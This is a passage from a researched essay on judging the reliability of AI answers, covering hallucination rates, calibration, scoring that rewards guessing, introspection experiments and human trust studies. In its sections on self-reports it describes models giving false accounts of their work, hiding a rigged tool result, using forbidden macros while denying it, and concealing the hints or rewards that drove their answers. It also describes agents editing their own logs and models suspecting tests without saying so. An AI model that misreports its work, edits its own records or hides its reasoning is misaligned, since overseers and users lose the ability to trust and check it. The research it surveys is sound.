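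To see what these rates mean for a reader, suppose two models each know the answers to half of 100 questions. One has a hallucination rate of 59%, so it gives 50 right answers and 29.5 wrong ones on average, and 50/79.5 is 63%. The other has a rate of 4%, so it gives 50 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and 50/52 is 96%. In general, with accuracy *a* and hallucination rate *h*, the share of answers that are right is

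*a* / (*a* + *h*(1 − *a*)).

In exchange, the second model leaves 48 questions unanswered, compared with about 20 for the first. A reader who can't check anything is still much better off with the second model.

Real models differ in knowledge too, which makes the choice harder. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, while Argon gets 48 right and 2 wrong. Fable gives 31 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. For someone who believes whatever she reads, Argon is the better source if a wrong answer harms her more than about three times as much as a right one helps her. A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model knows much, since the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%, belongs to a very small model, LFM3-1.7B.

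Models have improved a lot since the first version of the test. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested gave more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so only about 44% of the answers it gave were right. Much of the progress since then has come from greater knowledge. The most knowledgeable models still guess on about half the questions they can't answer, even after being told not to.

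Companies also publish their own hallucination rates, but comparing these can be misleading. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, first gave the model's rate as 4.2%, then as 2% later that day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model at maximum effort. The two companies' results may not conflict, because a hallucination rate depends on the questions and the formula. If a model gets 97 of 100 easy questions right, gets 2 wrong, and declines 1, wrong answers make up 2% of the total, but its hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis' formula is 67%.

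### Four signals of confidence

The traveller needs some sign of how sure the system is about tonight's answer, because she can't tell from an average whether that answer is one of the guesses.

One measure of a language model's confidence is the probability it gives to an answer. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. In a multiple-choice test, we can treat the probability it gives to the letter B as its confidence in option B. In 2023, OpenAI charted these probabilities against GPT-4's results, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the charts. After pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, GPT-4 was well calibrated, meaning that its confidence closely matched how often it was right. It was less well calibrated after reinforcement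 learning, a later stage in which developers reward the answers they prefer.

For written answers the probabilities are harder to use, because each one applies to a particular wording rather than to the claim it expresses. A model may give a low probability to "Paris is the capital" only because it could also have written "The capital is Paris". The traveller's phone also doesn't show her these probabilities.

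She could ask the system to state a percentage. That number is more generated text, and she has no reason to take it literally until somebody has compared such numbers with results. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Testers sort answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between the average confidence in each group and the share that was right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

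| Average stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 (80%) | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 15 points |
| 55% | 10 | 5 (50%) | 5 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.1 × 5, or 14 points. A user who knew this table could correct for the overconfidence by reading "95%" as 80%. But calibration error does not account for resolution, so a model that gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer scores zero. Wide groups can also hide errors, because overconfidence about medicines may cancel out underconfidence about trains.

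Developers can train a model to state better confidence percentages by including the Brier score in its reward. Kalai and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mehul Damani and others on training models to reason about their uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues also point out that exact percentages can sound absurd in conversation, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

People more often express doubt in words. "Probably" has no fixed value, but testers can collect the answers that a model marks with it and count how many are right. If 70% of the "probably" answers are right and so are 72% of the plain ones, the word tells the reader almost nothing. A model can also hedge by being vague, and say "sometime in autumn" when it isn't sure of the date. AA-Omniscience picks up some hedging of this kind. One model said it didn't know who first proposed a certain thought experiment but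 suggested two candidates, and the marking guide treats that as not attempted. (Whether readers adjust their trust when they see such words is a question for experiments on people.)

The last signal is agreement across repeated answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Anyone who asked three times would have seen that it was guessing. Agreement is less useful than disagreement because models can repeat an error, as GPT-4.1 often did in Ding's tests.

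Tests that ask each question once can't measure how consistently a model gets it right. A model that answers a simple question correctly 99% of the time will almost certainly pass a single trial, but has only a 37% chance of being right 100 times in a row. Google DeepMind built Humanity's First Exam to measure how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model, from another company, scored 92.4%. Artificial Analysis runs AA-Symmetry, a test of whether a model's decision stays the same when someone moves or rewords the options, or negates the question.

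### Why training and scoring can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, offer a two-part explanation of why models guess, with one part for each stage of training.

In pretraining, a model learns how probable each possible piece of text is. Someone could try to sort true statements from false ones by accepting every statement whose probability is above a cut-off. This works for facts that follow a pattern but fails for arbitrary facts that the training text didn't contain, such as the birthdays of obscure people, because the model has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated and false statements greatly outnumber true ones, its rate of false statements will be at least about twice the error rate of this sorting. So it will make errors even if every sentence it learned from was true.

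The prediction is more definite for arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. The number of facts that appear once is a guide to how many never appear, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can guess that there are plenty she hasn't seen.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed list and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know". Later training could make a language model behave more like that program, and the second part of the argument is about why it often doesn't.

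Most tests score a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", which rewards guessing. If one guess in five is right, a model that knows 50 of 100 answers and guesses the rest scores 60 and gives 40 false answers. An equally knowledgeable model that says "I don't know" instead of guessing scores only 50. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit for it.

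Their remedy is to take points off for errors and tell the model how many. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a model with probability *p* of being right expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, for 0.75 it is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and for 0.9 it is 9. Testers can then change *t* and see whether the model declines more often as errors become more expensive.

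This is the same rule the traveller uses for acting on a claim. She stands to lose ten times what she could gain, so she needs a system that answers as if it lost 10 points for each error, which means answering only when it is more than 91% sure. The original AA-Omniscience index takes off 1 point for an error, so a model trained to do well on it should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. Even if it did this perfectly, its least certain answers would be far too unreliable for her.

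Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since made the same case in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They call tests that state their penalties "open rubric" evaluations, and suggest making such versions of existing tests because special hallucination tests rarely get onto the main leaderboards. A hallucination test did get onto one in October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) made avoiding hallucination 5% of its main index, although accuracy on the same questions counts for 10%. The company's newer index for decision-making also includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, with an option to decline to answer.

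The argument about incentives is convincing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from scoring. Google got Argon's rate down to 4% while most tests still rewarded guessing, which is evidence against the 2025 paper's claim that only changing the mainstream tests can solve the problem. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of Argon's rise in the rankings to fewer hallucinations, so even a small reward in the scoring may have made the effort worthwhile. Giving models a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model can still gain by guessing when its search finds nothing.

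### Agreement with the user, and citations

The questions in AA-Omniscience are worded neutrally, but the traveller's may not be. If she writes "They're fine together, aren't they?", the system's answer may depend on how sycophantic it is.

Testers can measure this only by asking each question at least twice, once with the user favouring the right answer and once with the user favouring a wrong one. Suppose a model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions when nobody suggests an answer, 95% when the user suggests the right one and 60% when the user suggests the wrong one. Its average accuracy with suggestions is 77.5%, only 2.5 percentage points lower than without them. But the model agrees with users 95% of the time when they are right and 40% of the time when they are wrong, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. The same answer to a neutral question would have a ratio of 4,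 and testers who publish only the average would hide most of that drop.

The number-sequence experiment by Batista and Griffiths measured how sycophancy affects people testing their own guesses, so it doesn't show how often models endorse false claims about medicines. The negated questions in AA-Symmetry are closer to the traveller's case. If a system says yes to both "are they safe together?" and "are they dangerous together?", she learns only that it tends to say yes.

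Citations need a separate test, because a model can give a true answer with a useless reference. Someone has to open each source and decide whether it supports the sentence next to it. If an answer makes ten claims and cites one source for each of eight, and six of those sources support the claims, then 75% of its citations are accurate and 60% of its claims are supported. The second figure is more useful to someone who can't check the claims, because it also counts those with no source. Neither figure measures whether the sources themselves are right.

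The older legal research tools showed that access to real documents isn't enough to prevent unsupported answers. Newer tests are stricter about such answers. In Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, models do 120 private legal tasks. Markers check each piece of work against the source documents and give it no credit if it contains one important fabrication, even if it meets every other requirement. In another test, GDP.pdf, models answer questions about long professional documents. The best model in October met every requirement on only 33% of the tasks. Some of those failures may be omissions rather than false statements, but a reader who hasn't read the document wouldn't notice an omission either.

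### What a known answer leaves out

Researchers can only score AI systems on questions whose answers they know. AA-Omniscience takes its questions from published sources and keeps only those with a single short answer, so it doesn't cover whether a river will flood next week, a bank's secret reasons for a decision, or what led a model to its last reply. Results on checkable questions are only indirect evidence about such claims, and that evidence is weakest for the claims that differ most from those on the test.

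The AA-Omniscience figures probably understate how reliable AI systems are on ordinary questions, because the testers chose questions that only an expert should be able to answer and removed those that most models got right. Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that their grouping of models by reliability would hold for questions of a different difficulty. A system with search will also do better on many ordinary questions. The figures may overstate reliability on facts that hardly anyone has written down, since the theory of Kalai and colleagues predicts the most errors there.

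The overall figures also don't show differences between fields. In 2025, the top models in the test's six fields came from three companies, and the best model for law was not the best for health.

Artificial Analysis publishes some of its test questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, scores on the two sets were almost identical, with an average difference of 0.2 points. This makes it less likely that developers have inflated the scores by training models on the published questions.

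Testers can get a little closer to uncheckable claims by asking questions that they can answer and the model cannot. Kalai and colleagues mention encrypted messages as an example of a question too hard for any computer to answer. If a tester encrypts a message with a sound method, keeps the key and asks a model to decrypt it, the only honest reply is "I don't know". A model that gives a confident translation has made up an answer with no basis for one. A model that declines has passed a fairly easy version of the test, because an encrypted message looks unreadable, while an unanswerable question about medicines looks like any other question about medicines.

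## Tests of what AI systems say about themselves and their own work

Suppose the traveller asks the AI system on her phone how it reached its answer. It replies that it read the leaflets for both medicines, that it ruled out an interaction because the liver breaks them down differently, and that it feels confident. A pharmacist can check whether the medicines are safe together, but not whether the system read the leaflets, whether the reasoning about the liver led to its answer, or whether it feels anything.

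The company's logs may settle the matter of the leaflets. For the system's reasons and feelings, the only witness may be the system itself.

### Why there is no ordinary track record

Testers usually have no independent way to check a model's reports about its inner states. Models can also easily produce convincing reports, because they learn from text in which people describe their feelings, doubts and reasons. Developers then train models to describe themselves in approved ways.

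In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, points out that a model may correctly call itself a "transformer-based language model" only because its developers trained it to. Lindsey therefore requires more than accuracy before counting a self-description as introspection. The description must also be one that would have been different if the state it describes had been different, and the model must not have worked it out by reading its own earlier output. A description that the model would give whether or not it was true has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence for what it claims.

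Another requirement is privileged access, which means knowing one's own states in a way that others can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person feels but others have to infer from her face or words. In a test the same paper describes, a language model that had just written a sentence could correctly identify its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. This seemed to show privileged access, but a different model could identify the temperature just as well from only the prompt and the sentence.

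### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey tested whether a model could detect a concept inserted into its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. He recorded the activations just before a model answered a request such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words, which left a pattern that roughly represents dust. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into it, and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, he added the pattern to the model's activations while it answered.

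A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported detecting something before it used the word for that concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one.

To test whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model didn't say yes more often. It reported random patterns only when they were much stronger, and even then in just 9 of 100 trials.

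Zero false positives in 100 trials is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. A "yes" is therefore at least about seven times as likely with an injection as without one. If researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, a "yes" should raise their confidence that a given trial included an injection from 50% to at least 87%. A "no" is much weaker evidence. If every unsuccessful trial ended in a "no", that answer should lower their confidence only to about 44%.

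These figures apply when the model has been told about the experiment. Lindsey also asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", which is closer to what an ordinary user might ask. Opus 4.1 answered yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one, so a yes was only about twice as likely with an injection. Just 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept.

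Lindsey also warns that models add details nobody can verify. When he injected a pattern for text in capital letters, the model described it as "overly intense". The experiment supports the model's claim that it detected the pattern and its name for the concept, but the model may have invented the intensity.

### What the 2026 experiments add

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inject concepts into Claude, so the follow-up experiments have used models that anyone can download. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on two large models with 821 concepts. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tried it on models that process images as well as text.

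| Source | Model | Reported an injection when there was one | False reports without one | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | at least 20% | 0 of 100 | about 20% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | up to 54% | 0 of 30 | up to 14% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | up to 32% | 0 of 50 | up to 13% |
| *Did I See It or Think It?* | Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | none | 3% |

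The downloadable models are better at reporting that something happened than at saying what it was. When Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then make up its content, and they compare this with a well-known theory that people do the same when explaining their own behaviour. Naming the right concept may not require any detection, because injecting a pattern makes a model more likely to talk about that concept. Qwen3-VL-8B named the injected concept more often when it wasn't asked about its thoughts (9%) than when it was.

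*Latent Introspection* (2026) found evidence that models can detect more than the presence of an anomaly. When models had to pick which of nine concepts researchers had injected, their responses carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about the correct concept. Perfect identification would need about 3.2 bits, so the models had some information about the concept but were far from reliable at identifying it.

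When a model correctly says "yes" to a question about whether a thought was injected, the answer may be weaker evidence of detection than it seems, because injection can also bias the model toward saying yes. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and at one setting it said yes 29% of the time under injection. It said yes more often to the question about injected thoughts at that setting, so the bias explains only part of the effect.

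Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, noticed that in Lindsey's design "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd here" are true in exactly the same trials. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, they couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Their reports are evidence that something unusual happened, but hardly any evidence of whether it was in the activations or the prompt. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models can't introspect, and they think training could probably teach models to make the distinction.

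Other researchers have already trained models to detect injected concepts. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), such models accurately detect concepts that were not in their training, with no false positives in trials without an injection. Such a detector is useful, but its accuracy provides little evidence about whether a model's other statements about itself are true.

The least encouraging result comes from *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), which describes experiments that put models into an internal state associated with pain. The state changed the models' behaviour, and researchers could still detect it in the activations where the models formed their answers. They could also train a model to name the state without error. But without such training, models reported it no more often than matched controls did, however they were asked, except in one case where the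 excess was 2.2 percentage points. If the controls in that case had reported pain in 10% of trials, for example, a report would have a likelihood ratio of 1.22, enough to raise the probability that a model was in the state from 50% to 55%.

### Asking a model to predict its own behaviour

Researchers can also ask a model what it would do and then watch what it does. They need to compare the model's predictions with another predictor's, since anyone who knows AI systems well could guess that a chatbot will apologise when a user complains.

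Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model on records of how the first had behaved. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model still predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did, which suggests that it had information that wasn't in the records. It may have obtained this information by running through the situation internally and describing the result. That would be privileged access, but it wouldn't require the model to represent its own states as such.

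Models without this training do much worse. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how models behaved in nine tests, such as whether they gave in to pushback or lied under pressure. The models' predictions of their own behaviour had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did. When the models saw the exact test items first, the correlation rose to 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. But the same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28 with their own behaviour, and other models' statements about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own did. The largest models showed no clear advantage in self-knowledge.

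When a user asks an AI system "would you tell me if you weren't sure?", the answer is mostly a theory of how AI assistants behave, biased in the system's favour. Blandfort and Pawar taught models to make narrow predictions about their own behaviour by training them on records of it, but the training changed that behaviour.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers can test a model's stated reason for an answer by changing something that ought not to matter. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but answers C when the prompt includes a hint pointing to C. If this happens consistently, the hint is influencing the answer, and researchers can check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models used such hints but acknowledged them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time.

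Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give a clear example from Claude Opus 4.6. When a user asked for a random odd number, the model always gave one. When the instructions also contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number, and it never mentioned the reward. (The result is fragile, and small changes to the prompt can alter it.)

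A model's failure to mention a hint is therefore poor evidence that the hint did not affect its answer, and may become poorer evidence as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

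*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps others predict what the model will do. The model's own explanations helped more than explanations of its behaviour by models from other families, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the researchers also found it in Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning. This doesn't contradict Blandfort and Pawar, who asked for general predictions. A model may be better at explaining why it gave one particular answer than at predicting how it usually behaves.

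An experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues describe, supports the same conclusion. Plunkett's team trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making decisions, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have learned them from human text. But they may have been recalling something stored during training rather than observing how they were making a decision at the time.

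The traveller may not need to know whether her system's answer actually depended on the point about the liver, because a pharmacist can confirm that the reason is good pharmacology however the system reached its answer. But if an AI system turns down a bank customer's loan application and says that her income is too low, she wants to know whether that was the actual reason. A sensible reason that played no part in the decision would mislead her.

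### Agents' reports of their own work

AI agents now carry out long tasks and then report what they did. Their work leaves evidence, so someone can check a claim such as "All the tests passed" by running the tests again. But people use agents to save time, and they often read only the report.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two false or misleading reports from Claude models. In one, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculation tool that the researchers had secretly rigged. The tool returned 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The answer was right, but a user would have wrongly thought that it came from the tool. In the other, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, which are shortcuts in code. It used one anyway and wrote in its script that it had used none.

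A system may falsely tell a user that it has read the leaflets, because a careful adviser would have read them, much like the chatbot that assured a lawyer it had checked legal databases. These examples show that false reports happen, but not how often, and a user needs to know the rate to interpret a report of success.

Suppose an agent completes 900 of 1,000 tasks and always reports its successes correctly. The value of its word depends on what it says about the 100 failures:

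| Failures it admits | Reports of success | Share of those reports that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 50 | 950 | 95% |
| 90 | 910 | 99% |

If an agent never admits failure, its user learns nothing from its reports of success. Developers can try to train models to admit faults, but if they reward every admission, the model may also confess to faults it didn't commit. Suppose it admits 90 real failures and also wrongly reports 300 of its successes as failures. Only 23% of its confessions would be true, and users would waste time redoing good work. Developers therefore have to reward accurate reports, which they can do only on tasks where they know what happened.

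One way to check a model's reports about itself is to give it a fault deliberately, so that the correct answer is known, as it is with concept injection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* mentions work in which researchers gave models particular behaviours and then trained them to report those behaviours. Such work can't show that a model will also report a fault that it picked up by accident and that its developers have never noticed.

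*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an inquiry into a break-in by AI agents. The investigators relied mainly on the agents' own written records. The agents had altered parts of these records, and a log is independent evidence only if the agent can't edit it.

### Translating activations into text

When a model's own account isn't enough, researchers would like another source of evidence about what happens inside it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic trained two language models to provide it. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

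That reward doesn't require the description to be true. The researchers could check statements about the text the model was reading, and many were false. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the version for Opus 4.6 was right in 64% of its claims about the theme of a text, 28% of those about particular people or things, and 24% of those about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

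These figures don't show how accurately the tool describes a model's plans or suspicions, which is what people want it for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the tool's description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". They changed the description to fit "mouse", turned it back into activations and put the difference into the model. About half the time, this steered the poem away from "rabbit", usually to "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the description had captured something that affected the output.

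The researchers also used the tool to find cases where a model seemed to suspect it was being tested but didn't say so. The tool flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. It flagged test sessions more often, but did so less when the researchers made the tests more realistic. We would expect this pattern if the tool detects suspicion. But nobody knows in how many test sessions the model was actually suspicious, so nobody can calculate how many cases the tool missed, which we would also need to know to calculate a likelihood ratio.

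*How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained the same kind of tool on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, but started it on deliberately false descriptions. After training, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible, yet it rebuilt the activations almost as well as the normal version, accounting for 68% of their variation instead of 70%. Only 7.6% of the normal version's statements were plausible. The larger Anthropic version does much better, so these results may not carry over to it, but they show that rebuilding activations well doesn't guarantee that a tool's statements are true.

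The tool isn't a fully independent second source of evidence, since both of its halves start as copies of the model they examine. But they have a different task, and their training doesn't reward them for pleasing a user. If the tool's output disagrees with the model's own account, an investigator has a reason to look further.

The tool has been most convincing when it led to something people could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data in which translated questions still had their original foreign-language answers. According to Lindsey's December update, Anthropic now wants such tools for practical safety work, but his team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

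### When an AI system says it is conscious

Many people immediately dismiss an AI system's statements that it enjoys a conversation or has subjective experience. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) argues that this is bad method, whether or not AI systems are conscious.

Petruzella observes that people treat AI output as testimony on most subjects. They believe it about the Battle of Hastings, argue with it and accept its corrections. He adds that trusting it more on some subjects than on others is still trusting testimony. People even take some of its statements about itself seriously, such as "I'm uncertain about this". But they stop treating its output as testimony when it says that it finds something interesting, where believing it might create moral obligations. The system learned about Hastings from human text too, so the usual explanation, that it is repeating human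 text, does not justify treating the two cases differently.

Petruzella also finds a double standard in how people interpret training. People tend to accept a system's denial that it has feelings, but when it claims to have them, they blame its training. Developers can train a system to say either. He thinks sceptics should say in advance what evidence would change their minds. He asks them only to assess the claims as they would other testimony, not to believe them.

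Petruzella himself sets out the opposing case, which is that the two kinds of claim have different origins. Historians studied documents about Hastings and wrote down what they found, and developers trained models on those accounts. Text about feelings records human feelings. It can teach a model how to describe an experience, but it contains no evidence about whether the model has experiences.

Petruzella replies that people's reports of pain have no outside chain of evidence either. We believe them because we think people have access to their own feelings, and whether an AI system has such access is the question at issue. This reply is weaker than it looks, because each of us has felt pain, and other people have similar bodies and learned the word "pain" largely by being hurt, while a language model learned it from text. He also says that we trust AI systems on facts we haven't checked,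 but in those cases we can usually point to similar facts that somebody has checked.

The likelihood ratio shows how far both positions can be right. If training determines the answer, a conscious system and an unconscious one with the same training are about equally likely to say "I am conscious". Suppose the probability is 50% for the conscious system and 45% for the unconscious one. Someone who gave the system a 10% chance of being conscious should raise that estimate to 11% after hearing it say so. If its developers have trained it to deny being conscious, and it would do so whether or not it was, a denial should leave the estimate at 10%.

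The system's claim is therefore almost no evidence, as the sceptics say, and Petruzella is right that its denial is no better.

Better evidence would be a report that changed when the relevant internal state changed, and that training on human text wouldn't have produced anyway. Concept injection comes closest, but only as evidence that a system has access to a state. As Singh and colleagues point out, a simple program could print "my activations have changed" whenever some number passed a limit. Few people would think the program felt the change. The pain experiments show that the absence of a report is also weak evidence.

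## Experiments on how people set their trust

Even when the traveller can see a good test record, she has to decide how far to believe each answer. Researchers can measure how well people do this in experiments, because the researchers control which answers are right and don't tell the participants.

### How to measure appropriate reliance

The aim of getting people to rely on a system appropriately goes back to Lee and See's 2004 review, subtitled "Designing for Appropriate Reliance". People do this when they accept the system's right advice and reject its wrong advice. An experiment therefore has to include both right and wrong advice and count how often people accept each.

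Suppose a participant sees 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. She accepts 45 of the right answers and 35 of the wrong ones, so she judges 60 correctly, counting the 15 wrong ones she rejected. The researchers then put a warning on every answer, and she accepts 35 right answers and 25 wrong ones. She now accepts fewer wrong answers, but she still judges 60 correctly because she also rejects ten more right ones. The warning lowered her trust without helping her tell right answers from wrong ones. If she had still accepted 45 right answers but only 20 wrong ones, she would have judged 75 correctly.

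An experiment with only wrong answers can't distinguish these two outcomes, and some of the most striking results of 2026 come from such experiments.

The choice of measure also affects whether a warning appears to help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the example, the warning reduces this share from 35 in 80 (44%) to 25 in 60 (42%), which looks like a slight improvement, although she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

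When participants give a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which measures resolution but not calibration. The AUC is the probability that a participant is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

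In one experiment, 310 people answered six questions each, and those who asked for advice saw one of three recorded wrong answers. People without AI said "I don't know", or something equivalent, 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people with AI. In an earlier version with a live model, the rate fell from 36% to 6%.

The three larger experiments added a financial incentive for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically.

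| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 812 people, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| The same, with money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 843 people, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| The same, with money and reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 853 people, automatic advice, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
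| The same, with money and reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the groups with no money at stake, 27.5% of responses were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. On about 18 of every 100 questions, the advice replaced a correct answer that people would have given on their own, so it did more than fill gaps in their knowledge.

The first of the larger experiments also asked how confident people were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI or money, average confidence was 29.6, close to the 28% they got right. With AI, average confidence was 75.9, but they got 10% right.

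People were more careful when money was at stake. They asked for advice less often (4.9 times in six questions instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in another) and got more answers right. When they were also reminded before each question, they declined more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would do less to encourage declining when AI was available, but they found no sign of this.

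Under these payments, a participant should answer only when she is more than 50% sure. People with AI and money at stake had an average confidence of 73.5, so answering usually made sense given how sure they were, but they were too confident. Based on the figures in the table, they stood to lose about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without AI and nothing for anyone who declined every question.

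These experiments can't show how people treat advice that is normally accurate. No group received correct advice, so we can't compare how often people accepted correct and incorrect advice. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain the results, because the tool was unreliable. But participants didn't know that when they decided. Someone who expects an AI system to get nine in ten such questions right, and would get three in ten right herself, should take its advice rather than say "I don't know". The experiments do show that people failed to notice that the advice was wrong, even on questions that many of them would have answered correctly without help.

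### The gap between a model's confidence and its readers'

A model may give a doubtful answer and a well-founded one in the same tone. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) measured how this affects readers' ability to judge answers. The researchers recorded the probability that each of three older models assigned to its own answers. They then showed people the answers and the models' explanations, but not the probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Across the two main experiments, 301 people judged 40 answers each.

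With the explanations the models gave by default, readers could barely separate right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models are themselves overconfident on average, but in this experiment the models' probabilities contained much more information about which answers to doubt than readers could get from the text.

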